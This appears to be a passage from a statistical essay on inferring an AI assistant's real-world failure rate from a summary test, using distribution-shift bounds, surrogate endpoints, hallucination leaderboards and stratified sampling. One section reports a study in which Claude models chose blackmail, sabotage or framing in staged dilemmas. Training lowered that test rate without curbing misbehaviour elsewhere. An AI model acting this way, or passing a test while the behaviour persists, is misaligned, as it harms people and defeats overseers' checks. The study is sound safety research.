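With *B* = 20 and a test rate of 2.5%, the real rate is at most 50%. It would reach 50% if the assistant always failed on a particular 2.5% of the test inputs, never failed on the rest, and those inputs made up half of its real conversations. The bound should also allow for sampling error. Using 3.5%, the upper end of the interval from human labels, raises it to 70%. To promise a real rate of at most 5% from the 2.5% test rate, the maker would have to show that no input is more than twice as common in use as in the test.

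That condition applies to single inputs as well as categories. Long documents are five times as common among users as in the test, which would give a bound of 12.5%. But scanned contracts with handwritten changes might be a hundred times as common, and a maker who sorted inputs only by length wouldn't notice.

The other bound copes with inputs that the test lacks altogether. It uses the *total variation distance*, which is the sum of *u*(*x*) − *t*(*x*) over all inputs that are more common in real use than in the test. A chance of failure cannot exceed 1, so the input gap cannot exceed this sum:

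real rate ≤ test rate + total variation distance.

For short and long documents, the distance is 0.4, so the bound is 42.5%, although the reweighted rate was 4.5%. Across all of the assistant's uses, the distance is at least 0.8 because 80% of real conversations are of kinds that the test lacks. The bound is therefore at least 82.5%, which is worse than the 80.5% that follows from the operational profile alone. A useful bound of 3.5% would require a distance of 0.01, so the test and real use would have to be almost identical.

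### The domain adaptation bound

Total variation is so wide because it counts every difference between two sets of inputs, including differences that have no bearing on errors. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, add that nobody can estimate it accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. They looked for a narrower distance in the setting of yes-or-no classifiers, such as a spam filter trained on current users' email (the source) and then given to a new user (the target). For every classifier in a chosen family, they proved that

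target error ≤ source error + ½ *d* + λ,

plus an allowance for sampling.

The source error is the filter's error rate on labelled email from current users. The distance *d* measures how different that email and the new email look to classifiers in the family. Two of these classifiers might disagree on 10% of the current users' email and 30% of the new email, a difference of 20 percentage points. The distance is twice the largest such difference across all pairs of classifiers, and estimating it requires only unlabelled messages.

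The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error, source plus target, that any single classifier in the family could achieve. It is small when one filter could serve everybody, which is plausible if users mostly agree about what counts as spam. Unlabelled email cannot establish that λ is small. Two new users might receive messages just like everyone else's, so that the distance *d* is zero for both, but one might agree with current users about what is spam while the other wants exactly the messages they reject. A filter with an error rate of 2.5% for current users would also have a rate of 2.5% for the first new user, but 97.5% for the second. Only labels from the two users can distinguish them, and a developer with enough target labels to estimate λ can use those labels to measure the target error directly.

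The allowance for sampling can also be large, and it grows with the family's VC dimension, a standard measure of how complex a set of classifiers is. For a VC dimension of 1,000, the published formula gives about 23 percentage points at 95% confidence, even with 10 million unlabelled inputs from each side. The assistant's maker cannot get a number from the theorem, which does not cover open-ended output. But the maker faces the same obstacle, because comparing users' documents with test documents, however closely, does not show whether users would accept the summaries.

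### Omitted variables

Reweighting by visible features also gives the wrong rate when something outside those features affects both failure and the mix of inputs. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) point out in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* that this factor may lie outside the text, such as who wrote it, or may be in the text but missing from the numerical representation the method uses. They therefore assume covariate shift and overlap only for the full text together with the unseen variables, which is weaker than the usual assumption.

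Their starting point is an estimate that combines reweighting with a model that predicts the error on each input. They then add the most that omitted variables could contribute:

worst-case error = adjusted estimate + *ρ* × *C*<sub>Y</sub> × *C*<sub>D</sub> × *σ* × *ν*.

The analyst can estimate *σ* and *ν* from the data. *σ* is how far the errors typically fall from what the visible features predict, and *ν* is the root mean square of the weights, which rises as overlap gets worse. The other three describe the omitted variables, so the analyst has to assume them. *C*<sub>Y</sub> is how much of the remaining variation in errors these variables would explain, *C*<sub>D</sub> is how much more the weights would vary if they were calculated using these variables too, and *ρ* is how closely the two effects are correlated. If any of the three is zero, the bias is zero, so a variable that makes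 failure more likely causes no bias if it is equally common in test and use.

Lin and colleagues tried this on GPT-4.1 with MATH, a set of competition problems that they expected to be in the model's training data, and two altered versions, one that changes surface details such as the numbers and one that changes the logic of the problem. The adjusted estimate was too optimistic for both, and further off when the logic had changed. Adding the allowance for omitted variables closed the gap once the assumed strength was high enough, but finding that strength required the true results on the altered problems. Under most of the simpler language representations they tested, the original problems and those with changed logic overlapped almost perfectly, so a developer who used one of these representations to look for a shift would have found very little.

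They also trained small models to minimize the worst-case error, and the results show how far the strength can vary. For predicting the emotional tone of sentences, the models performed best on the target with a product *ρC*<sub>Y</sub>*C*<sub>D</sub> of about 0.8. For detecting hate speech on one social network after training on another, the best value was about 0.06. Larger values made the models too cautious and reduced their performance.

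These numbers were training settings, not direct measurements, but they give a rough idea of how much the assistant's estimate could change. When its test is sorted by length, *σ* = 0.155 and *ν* = 1.67. A product of 0.06 would raise the reweighted 4.5% to a worst case of about 6%, and a product of 0.8 would raise it to about 25%. Lin and colleagues suggest choosing a value by hiding a recorded variable and seeing how much it would have explained. The maker could hide document length, assuming that nothing it failed to record matters much more than length.

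### Surrogate endpoints

Medical researchers have a similar problem when the outcome they care about is rare or takes years to appear. They measure a quicker surrogate, such as blood pressure in place of heart disease. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed the strict condition that a test of whether treatments differ in their effect on the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether they differ in their effect on the true outcome. In practice, the two main criteria are that the surrogate carries information about the true outcome and that, once we know a patient's history on the surrogate, knowing their treatment gives no further information about their risk of that outcome.

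A treatment that affects the outcome by a route other than the surrogate violates the second criterion. A cancer drug may shrink tumors and also poison patients, so tumor size alone doesn't predict who will survive. For the same reason, a surrogate is valid only for particular treatments. Prentice thinks blood pressure might serve for comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not for comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. The criteria are hard to check, as Molenberghs and colleagues (2002) note, and they match Prentice's definition exactly only for yes-or-no outcomes.

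For the assistant, the failure rate on summaries is the surrogate, the failure rate across all uses is the true outcome, and a change to the system is the treatment. Connecting the assistant to web search may greatly reduce errors on factual questions without changing its summaries. Training it to stick closely to a supplied document may do the reverse. In both cases, the summary test does not capture the full effect on the true outcome. Prentice also required only a qualitative link, so even an ideal surrogate would support a claim that one version fails less than another, but would not let us convert a 2.5% failure rate on summaries into a failure rate for advice.

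Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, applies a later version of the theory to companies that use offline tests to decide whether to release a change. Such a company needs to know whether changes that improve the test score also tend to improve the outcome for users. Schultzberg proves that this is logically independent of Prentice's condition. A proxy can meet that condition within every experiment and still be useless for predicting which changes will help, and the reverse can happen too.

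Checking whether a change's effect on the test predicts its effect on users requires a record of past changes with both effects measured, and noise in the measurements hides part of the relationship. In one of Schultzberg's worked examples, the test effect truly explains 60% of the variation in the user effect, but the raw data would show 24%. In a real collection of 183 changes from the Upworthy Research Archive, which holds a news site's experiments, the relationship was weak even though both effects were precisely measured, so noise was not the explanation. The decision rule sent every one of those changes to a live experiment. News experiments are limited evidence about AI failures in particular, but they show that a team can measure a proxy very well and still be unable to rely on it.

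*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) draws the same comparison with clinical trials and separates the assumptions that a developer can check with conversation data from those that need real-world outcomes. The developer of a contract summarizer, for example, can check document lengths in its logs, but it would have to follow users to learn whether bad summaries led them to sign bad contracts.

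### Transportability

The reweighting formula works for some variables and not for others, and the data may not show which. *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) illustrates this with a treatment tested in Los Angeles and intended for New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment's effect depends on age, and people of the same age respond alike in both cities, researchers can average the effects for each Los Angeles age group, weighted by New York's age distribution. This is the same calculation as for short and long documents.

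Now suppose that the researchers did not record age but did record language proficiency, which rises with age and has no influence on the treatment. Proficiency is higher in New York. If this is because New Yorkers are older, some adjustment is necessary. If New Yorkers learn earlier and the two cities have the same age distribution, the Los Angeles result applies unchanged, and reweighting by proficiency would make it wrong. The recorded data can be identical in both cases. Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that transportability is a causal notion, not a statistical one, because researchers need to know why the populations differ. Their method is to draw a diagram of what influences what and mark each mechanism that may differ between the two places. Any unmarked mechanism is assumed to work the same way in both. From the completed diagram, researchers can derive the right formula for carrying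 the result over or show that none exists.

The assistant's maker could make the language-proficiency mistake with the tone of requests. Suppose that only document length affects failure and that users upload long documents 10% of the time, as in the test, so the true rate remains 2.5%. In the test, every long document happened to come with a formal request and every short one with a casual request. Among users, half of the requests are formal, whatever the document's length. Reweighting by tone would give formal requests a weight of 5 and produce an estimate of 4.5%, almost double the true rate. A method that computes weights from a general representation of the text will pick up many features like tone, and the maker can't tell from the weights alone which of them affect failure.

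### The argument from a shared cause

The maker might argue that the rate for summaries carries over to other uses because the same mechanism is at work in both. Language models produce plausible text whether or not they have support for it, so, on this argument, a model that rarely invents things in summaries will rarely invent them in other answers.

There is some truth to this, but the two kinds of failure also have separate causes. When the assistant summarizes a contract, all the information is in front of it, and it fails by misreading a table or attributing a duty to the wrong party. When it answers a question from memory, it can fail because the fact was rare in its training data, absent from it, or contradicted by other sources. Careful reading doesn't prevent these failures of memory. In Pearl and Bareinboim's kind of diagram, the maker would have to mark the source of the information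 as different between the two tasks. Because that source directly affects the chance of failure, reweighting the documents can't correct for the difference.

Prentice's criterion suggests that the argument holds when a change acts on the tendency the tasks share. Training the model to admit uncertainty does this, so the failure rates on summaries and factual questions may well fall together. Improving how the model reads tables will help only the tasks with tables. If that improvement halved the failure rate on summaries, the assistant's overall rate would fall by only 0.25 percentage points, because summaries are a fifth of its use.

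With web search, a model answers factual questions from retrieved text, which makes the task more like summarization. Search also adds new failures, such as retrieving an outdated page. Vendors of legal research tools advertised their products as free of hallucinations because the tools drew on retrieved documents. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) recounts that a preregistered evaluation later found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

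A larger test of the same kind would not show whether the rate carries over to other uses. Reynolds points out that high scores on legal questions with supplied texts fit both "good at legal reasoning" and "good at answering questions about supplied texts". These descriptions differ only on work that the test leaves out, such as finding current law and writing a memo that cites it. Mukundan and colleagues make the general point that if two accounts agree on everything observed, more observations of the same sort cannot decide between them. Another 20,000 summaries would narrow the interval around 2.5% without showing whether the assistant is reliable in general or only when the answer is in the supplied text. Answering that question requires failure counts from several tasks, which show whether the rates move together.

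Good evidence about other tasks may also be unconnected to the evidence about summaries. The maker might show that its test summaries predict users' summaries, and that a set of exam questions predicts users' factual questions. Both findings could be sound without showing that performance on summaries predicts performance on factual questions. Reynolds recommends writing down the system, population, conditions, outcome and period at the start and end of each step, then checking that each step begins where the previous one ended.

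### How far test prompts lie from real ones

Researchers can compare test inputs with real ones without grading any responses. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared two widely used sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. On a measure based on word frequencies, average similarity was 0.18 between prompts within the benchmarks and 0.057 between benchmark prompts and real queries. A measure based on a neural network's representation of meaning gave 0.19 and 0.055. By two further measures of distance, the benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the real queries, so agreement between the two benchmarks would not show that either represents ordinary use.

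Real prompts also vary by time and place. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) compares English prompts from the chat collection WildChat across time, user groups and places. The shift was larger between places than over time. On MAUVE, where a lower score means a larger shift, prompts from different places averaged 0.05, while earlier and later prompts averaged 0.54.

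They then trained small models on one group's prompts and compared them with models trained on prompts from the group that supplied the test. The models trained on a different group's prompts lost 73% of the comparisons on average. A response can lose a comparison and still be acceptable, so this is not a failure rate. The models had 7 to 14 billion parameters and learned to follow instructions from these prompts alone, so the result probably overstates the effect on a large commercial assistant. Still, a maker who tests only on documents from its first customers has reason to test on documents from new customers too.

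A distance of this kind can't be converted into a difference in failure rates. Benchmark prompts lie far from ordinary ones partly because their designers wanted to provoke failures, so the rate in ordinary use may well be lower. The failure rate could also change a great deal over a small distance, as with the mathematics problems whose altered logic most text representations did not capture. Even when a test produces no harmful responses, we can't put a limit on the rate in use without an assumption that connects the two populations, because the harm may be concentrated in prompts that the test rarely includes. Kaur also warns that LMSYS-Chat-1M represents ordinary use and not deliberate attacks. AdvBench and HarmBench might be far from ordinary conversation and close to what attackers send, as their designers intended. Checking this would require a large public collection of real attacks,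 and Kaur knows of none.

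## Testing whether failure rates on different tasks move together

Comparing several models, or several versions of one model, can show whether those that fail less on summaries also fail less on other work. Each model is a point on a chart, with its failure rate on the proxy task on the horizontal axis and its rate on another task on the vertical axis. If the points lie close to a line, a developer can test a new model on the proxy alone and estimate the other rate from the line. OpenAI has used this kind of fit to estimate failure rates in production from failure rates on difficult prompts. The method doesn't require knowing why the two rates move together, but a shared cause would be a reason to expect the pattern to continue.

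### Fitting a line

The assistant's maker wants to stop grading factual answers for every new version, because someone has to research each answer. Suppose the maker has already graded six earlier versions on both tasks.

| Version | Failure rate on summaries | Failure rate on factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0% | 14% |
| 2 | 5.0% | 13% |
| 3 | 4.5% | 10% |
| 4 | 4.0% | 11% |
| 5 | 3.5% | 8% |
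| 6 | 3.0% | 9% |

Least squares, the usual way of fitting a line, makes the squared vertical distances from the points to the line as small as possible. It gives

factual rate = 2.4% + 1.94 × summary rate.

The new version fails on 2.5% of summaries, so the line gives 7.3% for factual questions. The correlation between the two columns is 0.91, which looks convincing, but six points leave a lot of room for error. The 95% prediction interval for one new model is

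estimate ± *t* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*n* + (*x*₀ − *x̄*)² / Σ(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)²).

Here *s* is the typical distance of the points from the line (1.1 percentage points), *x*₀ is the new version's summary rate (2.5%), and *x̄* is the average summary rate of the *n* earlier versions (4.3%). The multiplier *t* is 2.78 for six points and falls toward 1.96 as the number of points grows. The interval runs from 3.3% to 11.3%. It is wide partly because *x*₀ is below all six earlier rates, and the last term under the square root grows as *x*₀ gets further from *x̄*.

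Over 3.5 million factual conversations a month, that range amounts to between about 115,000 and 395,000 wrong answers. The line still helps. With a 2.5% failure rate on summaries, it narrows the range for the assistant's overall failure rate from between 0.5% and 80.5% to between 1.6% and 49.5%. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from code, advice and the unclassified conversations, for which the maker still has no data.

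The summary rates also have sampling errors. If the maker tested each version on 1,000 summaries, chance would account for about a third of the variation among the six rates, which makes the fitted line flatter than the true relationship. This does no harm if the new version's rate also comes from 1,000 summaries, but the line would be too flat for a rate measured on 20,000.

### Ranking and level

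Two tasks agree in *ranking* when they put models in the same order. They agree in *level* when one rate can be converted into the other. Ranking is enough for choosing between two models, but naming a rate needs agreement in level. The usual measure of agreement in ranking is Spearman's rank correlation. When there are no ties, it is

1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *d* is the difference between a model's places in the two rankings. It equals 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed orders, and is near 0 when the orders are unrelated.

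*HALOGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) is an early comparison of this kind, which tested 14 models from 2023 and 2024 on nine tasks. For most tasks, software splits a response into single facts and checks each one against a suitable source, such as the original article for a summary or an index of real packages for a program. The hallucination score is the share of a response's facts that fail the check, averaged over the responses that were not refusals. The models are long out of date, but the pattern across tasks is still instructive.

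| | Summaries | Simplified texts | Biographies | Yes-or-no questions with justifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3% | 5% | 13% | 86% |
| Llama-3 70B | 2% | 8% | 35% | 87% |
| Llama-2 70B | 3% | 7% | 34% | 84% |
| Llama-2 13B | 3% | 9% | 51% | 58% |
| OLMo 7B | 9% | 14% | 62% | 87% |
| RedPajama 3B | 16% | 37% | 68% | 39% |

Summarizing a text and simplifying it are similar tasks, and in both the model works from a source. Across all 14 models, the rank correlation between hallucination scores on these two tasks is 0.91. Between summaries and biographies, which the models wrote from memory, it is 0.79. That is still fairly high, and choosing a model for biographies by its summary score would have worked much better than picking one at random.

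Summary scores predict the level of biography scores poorly. GPT-4, Llama-2 70B and Llama-2 13B all scored 3% on summaries, but 13%, 34% and 51% on biographies. A line fitted to all 14 data points predicts a biography score of 41% for a new model with a summary score of 2.5%, with a prediction interval from 6% to 75%. The slope depends heavily on two weak models, Alpaca 7B and RedPajama 7B, which scored 70% and 46% on summaries. One extra percentage point on summaries goes with half a point more on biographies if these two are included, and 2.4 points more if they are excluded.

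On the yes-or-no questions, the correlation with summaries is −0.48, so the models that were better at summarizing tended to do worse. Much of this is explained by the design of the questions. The right answer is always yes in the group about whether a number is prime, and always no in the two groups about senators' education and flight connections. A model's tendency to favor one answer can therefore largely determine its score, and 13 of the 14 models did worse than a coin flip would have. GPT-4's 86% can't be used to estimate how often it was wrong on the yes-or-no questions that people ordinarily asked it.

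Other sets were also built to provoke errors. One contains requests for references that support false claims, and another contains questions about a famous meeting between two people whose lives did not overlap. Ravichander and colleagues concluded that no single domain is highly predictive of the others, but part of the disagreement may come from the different tricks used in each set. Failure rates on these tasks might agree more or less closely in ordinary use.

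Their published correlations are also based on ranking models by a "utility score" instead of the hallucination score. A refusal earns zero utility on tasks that call for an answer. Llama-2 70B declined about a third of the biography requests, so it ranks below Llama-2 7B on utility (0.43 against 0.47), although the biographies it wrote had a lower hallucination score (34% against 51%). A maker who wants to predict how often delivered answers are wrong would need the hallucination scores.

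### A few related models

The pattern is less consistent among newer models. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi et al., 2025) reports scores for 15 models on four tests of factual accuracy. The grounding test checks whether a long answer stays within a supplied document, which makes it the closest of the four to summarizing. The parametric test asks factual questions that a model must answer from memory, the search test gives the model a web search tool, and the multimodal test asks about images.

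| | Grounding | Parametric | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% | 63.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | 30.7% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% | 30.6% | 73.2% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 57.1% | 74.8% |

Google DeepMind's launch announcement, *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025), reports that errors fell by 55% on search and 35% on the parametric test between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, but rose by a fifth on grounding, from 25.8% to 31.0%. The newer model scored 20 points higher on search and 5 points lower on grounding. The 95% intervals on these scores are about 2 points either way, so chance does not explain why they moved in opposite directions. A company that had used grounding as its proxy when switching models would have wrongly forecast more errors in its search product.

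Across all 15 models, the rank correlation between grounding and search is 0.04, so the two rankings are practically unrelated. Without Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which came first and second on grounding but near the bottom on search, the correlation rises to 0.54. A test of only the other 13 models would therefore have shown a moderate relationship. Neither figure is precise. If the 15 models were independent of one another, a 95% interval around 0.04 would run from about −0.5 to 0.5.

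These models also come from only four companies. Models from one company often share training data and methods, so a second model from the same company may add little independent evidence. If each company's models all behaved alike, the chart would in effect have only four data points. The concern is stronger for the assistant's six versions, because they all come from one company. The trend across them may hold for the seventh version but fail once the company builds on a different underlying model.

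Later releases have not settled the question. In March 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest scores on both the search test (85.6%) and the parametric test (78.9%), according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). It scored 1.8 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro on the search test and 2.5 points higher on the parametric test, but sampling error alone could produce gains of that size.

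The definition of failure can also change how models rank on a single test. On the multimodal test, Cheng and colleagues count a response as accurate only if it covers the essential facts and contradicts nothing known. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks first on that measure, with 46.9% against 41.5% for GPT-5 mini. But GPT-5 mini contradicts the facts less often, in 35% of responses against 41%, and scores lower on accuracy because it omits essential facts more often. A fit between two tasks should use the same definition of failure on both, or it will confuse false statements with omissions.

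### New documents for the same task

A failure rate can change a lot even when the task stays the same. In April 2025, the lowest hallucination rate on Vectara's summarization leaderboard was 0.7%, for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro had a rate of 1.1%. So many of the top models had similarly low rates that the test could hardly distinguish them. Later that year, Vectara replaced its 1,000 articles with more than 7,700, covering law, medicine, finance and other fields. Some are as long as 32,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), and about half are complex texts, such as an electronics reference manual.

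The lowest rate on the new articles was 3.3%, for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 13.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. Rates were higher on complex articles than on simple ones and generally rose with length. Vectara changed the summarizing instructions at the same time, so the articles may not account for the whole increase.

A line fitted to the old rates would not have been valid for the new ones. The assistant's maker would have the same problem if it switched to harder test documents. Suppose the new documents doubled the summary rate from 2.5% to 5% without any change to the assistant. The line would then predict a rate of 12.1% for factual questions instead of 7.3%, and the maker might delay a release over an increase in errors that had not happened. To keep using the line, the maker would have to run the old versions of the assistant on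 the new documents and refit it.

Gemini 3 Pro also ranked differently on Vectara's new leaderboard than in FACTS. It had the highest average across the four FACTS tests and came fourth of 15 on grounding, but missed Vectara's top 25. The two leaderboards cover different sets of models, so the places are not directly comparable. Still, the gap suggests that the same model can perform quite differently on two tests of whether it keeps to a supplied text.

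### Questions with no document

AA-Omniscience, a test from Artificial Analysis, is less like summarizing. It has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, and models get no documents or tools. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) tell each model to answer only if it is confident. The main score, which runs from −100 to 100, adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer, and gives nothing for an abstention. At launch, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8.

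Jackson and colleagues compared the AA-Omniscience results with the company's Intelligence Index, which combined ten tests of general ability. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on the Index and badly on AA-Omniscience, while Llama 3.1 405B, an older model, did the reverse. They conclude that general ability does not reliably predict either knowledge or a low hallucination rate. Within AA-Omniscience, models from three different laboratories led in the six subject areas, so a developer could not safely assume that a rate measured on law questions would hold for software questions.

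A model can know more than another and still guess more often when it does not know the answer. GPT-5 at its high setting had one of the two highest accuracies, 39%, but it gave a wrong answer to 81% of the questions it did not get right. Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of 16% and answered 26% of the remaining questions wrongly. Across all questions, GPT-5 was therefore wrong on about 49% and Haiku on about 22%.

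Scores have since risen greatly. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%, even though Artificial Analysis had removed questions that had become too easy. These figures imply that it gave wrong answers to about 12% of all questions, or about 57% of those it did not get right. Artificial Analysis calls the second percentage the hallucination rate. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rates, at 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B at 8%. LFM3-1.7B is a very small model and probably achieves its low rate by declining most questions.

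A line fitted to data from 2025 models would have to extend far beyond that data to reach any of these results, and it would change with the choice of denominator.

### Where the relationship holds

Scores on some pairs of tests move together very closely. When Artificial Analysis launched the new version of AA-Omniscience in October 2026, it compared 86 models' scores on the published questions with their scores on questions it keeps private. The correlation was 0.991 and the average difference was 0.2 points, so the two sets give nearly the same scores and ranking. But they contain the same kind of question, so this is close to the best agreement any two tests could show.

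The best-known evidence that accuracy on one kind of input can predict accuracy on another comes from image recognition. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), John Miller, Rohan Taori and colleagues tested many image classifiers on pictures like those in their training data and on pictures from a changed source, such as wildlife cameras in new places. Accuracy on the familiar pictures closely predicted accuracy on the new ones. This relationship held across different model designs, amounts of training data and lengths of training. It was weaker for some artificially corrupted images and for images of tissue samples from hospitals that had not supplied training data.

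They plotted accuracy on a probit scale, which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. The assistant's maker could usefully do the same with its failure rates, because a straight line fitted to raw percentages can predict a rate below zero.

The classifiers did the same job in both places, naming what was in a picture, and only the pictures changed. Moving from test documents to users' documents is a similar change, so the maker has some reason to expect that a version that does better on the first will do better on the second. Moving from summaries to factual questions, however, changes the job itself. The tissue samples show that the relationship can weaken even when the job stays the same, and someone who had seen only the cases where it held might not have guessed which one would fail.

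AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps with software tools, fall somewhere in between. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of six agent benchmarks in which the rank correlations between pairs ranged from 0.32 to 0.85. If both sets of scores roughly follow bell curves, two benchmarks with a correlation of 0.85 rank a random pair of agents in the same order about 83% of the time. At 0.32 they do so about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A correlation of 0.85 would therefore be useful for choosing an agent, but one of 0.32 is only a little better than guessing.

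Patel and colleagues also describe an industrial maintenance competition with 149 teams, in which the organizers ranked entries on a public leaderboard and then on hidden tasks. In the planning part, the rankings carried over fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.69 across 20 teams, but the average hidden score was 11.3 points below the public one. In the execution part, the correlation was −0.13, but only 13 teams had both scores, and the interval runs from −0.64 to 0.45. Patel and colleagues treat that result as only suggestive.

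*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) found the same difference between ranking and level when it tested how well a selection of tasks can represent a whole benchmark. Across eight agent benchmarks and six ways of selecting tasks, the predicted rankings stayed accurate on held-out data, but the predicted scores became substantially less accurate.

This evidence mostly supports the easiest of the five kinds of claim that the assistant's maker might publish. If past versions ranked in the same order on several tasks, the maker has decent grounds for saying that the new version fails less often than the old one on a similar task, but much weaker grounds for stating its failure rate.

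### Training on the proxy task

All of these fits assume that the new model was developed in roughly the same way as the old ones. If a developer trains a model on the proxy task, the failure rate on that task can drop while the failure rate in open-ended use stays the same. The model's point then lies off the fitted line, and a forecast from the proxy will be too optimistic.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) produced this effect on purpose in *Teaching Claude Why*. Their test used fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent can reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the harmful option in 22% of cases on average. The researchers then trained copies of it on new dilemmas with the same structure, using only examples in which the assistant behaved well. About 10,000 such examples lowered the rate to 15%.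 When the assistant also explained its ethical reasons in the examples, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

Judged by that test alone, the training had removed about 95% of the misbehavior. But misbehavior did not fall on separate automated audits, which cover a broader range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues point out that this makes such training risky, because it removes a way to detect bad behavior without much reducing the behavior itself. They saw something similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had been trained on dilemmas of this kind. It rarely resorted to blackmail in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

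Training on examples quite unlike the test, in which a user faces the dilemma and the assistant gives advice, produced a better result. With 3 million tokens of this advice, the model did as well on the test as with 85 million tokens of imitation dilemmas, and it had the best overall score for misaligned behavior on an older version of the audit. Its low failure rate on the dilemmas was informative here because the model could not have achieved it by learning the pattern of the test.

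So how a model reached its score matters as much as the score. In another set of their experiments, models were trained on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act). Those that recalled its contents better also tended to do better on the blackmail test, so one measurement did predict the other in that case. The effect of training can also depend on earlier training. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), two models given identical alignment training adopted different values because they had been trained on different documents beforehand. A maker who sees a kind of training lower both failure rates in one model can't be sure it will do so in the next.

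These experiments used older Claude models and tested for misconduct in staged dilemmas, not factual errors, but the same thing could plausibly happen with summaries. Suppose the assistant's maker trains the next version on thousands of corrected summaries, and the failure rate on summaries drops from 2.5% to 1%. The line then gives a failure rate of 4.4% for factual questions. If the training taught the model only to stick to a supplied document, the true rate may still be 7.3%, and users would receive about 100,000 more wrong answers a month than the maker forecast.

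Private test documents would not reveal the problem, because the model would have improved on those too. The line would be little help either, because a summary rate of 1% is so far below the rates of the six earlier versions that the prediction interval runs from zero to 9.7%, which includes a factual rate of 7.3%. The maker would have to grade factual answers again. A sample of 1,000 would measure the factual rate to within about 1.6 percentage points, far more precisely than the line could predict it.

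## Dividing real use into parts and sampling each part

The assistant's maker could use the line fitted to earlier versions to forecast the failure rate for factual questions, but not the rates for code or advice. To find those rates, people have to grade real conversations of each kind. The maker can then combine the rates, weighting each by its share of use in the operational profile. Statisticians call each part of the profile a *stratum* and the method *stratified sampling*.

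### The stratified estimate

Suppose stratum *h* makes up a share *w*ₕ of all conversations, and graders find a failure rate of *r*ₕ among *n*ₕ conversations drawn from it at random. The estimate of the overall rate is again the weighted sum Σ *w*ₕ*r*ₕ, and its variance is

variance = Σ *w*ₕ² × *r*ₕ(1 − *r*ₕ) / *n*ₕ.

The variance formula omits a correction for sampling without replacement, which is negligible when a stratum holds millions of conversations.

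Suppose human graders find failure rates in live conversations of 2.5% for summaries (the same as in the test), 9% for factual questions, 5% for code and 6% for advice. Multiplying each rate by that category's share of use gives 0.5, 3.15, 1.25 and 0.9 percentage points, for a total of 5.8. Factual questions account for more than half the total.

The other 5% of conversations, which fit no category, could add 0 to 5 points. The overall rate is therefore between 5.8% and 10.8% before sampling error, or 580,000 to 1.08 million failed conversations a month. Applying the proxy's 2.5% to all 10 million conversations would have given 250,000.

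Sampling the leftover conversations is the easiest way to narrow this range. Researchers can draw a random sample from "anything else" without describing its contents first, as long as they have a list of the conversations that fit nowhere else. If graders looked at 200 of them and found 20 failures, the 95% Wilson interval for that stratum would run from 6.6% to 14.9%. The stratum would then contribute between 0.3 and 0.7 points instead of between 0 and 5. Grading is the difficult part. If graders could not decide whether 40 of the 200 replies were failures, a fifth of the stratum would remain unmeasured and could still contribute as much as a full point.

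### Dividing the labels among the strata

With a budget of 2,000 human labels for the four measured strata, the simplest plan is to allocate them in proportion to use. Jerzy Neyman showed in 1934 that the variance is lowest when each stratum's sample is proportional to its size multiplied by its standard deviation. For a failure rate, the standard deviation is √(*r*(1 − *r*)), so

*n*ₕ = *n* × *w*ₕ√(*r*ₕ(1 − *r*ₕ)) / Σ *w*ⱼ√(*r*ⱼ(1 − *r*ⱼ)).

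For factual questions, the standard deviation is √(0.09 × 0.91), or 0.286. Multiplied by their share of 0.35, this gives 0.100. The four products add up to 0.2215, so factual questions get 0.100/0.2215, or about 45%, of the labels.

| | Share of use | Failure rate | Labels, proportional | Labels, Neyman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 20% | 2.5% | 421 | 282 |
| Factual questions | 35% | 9% | 737 | 904 |
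| Code | 25% | 5% | 526 | 492 |
| Advice | 15% | 6% | 316 | 322 |

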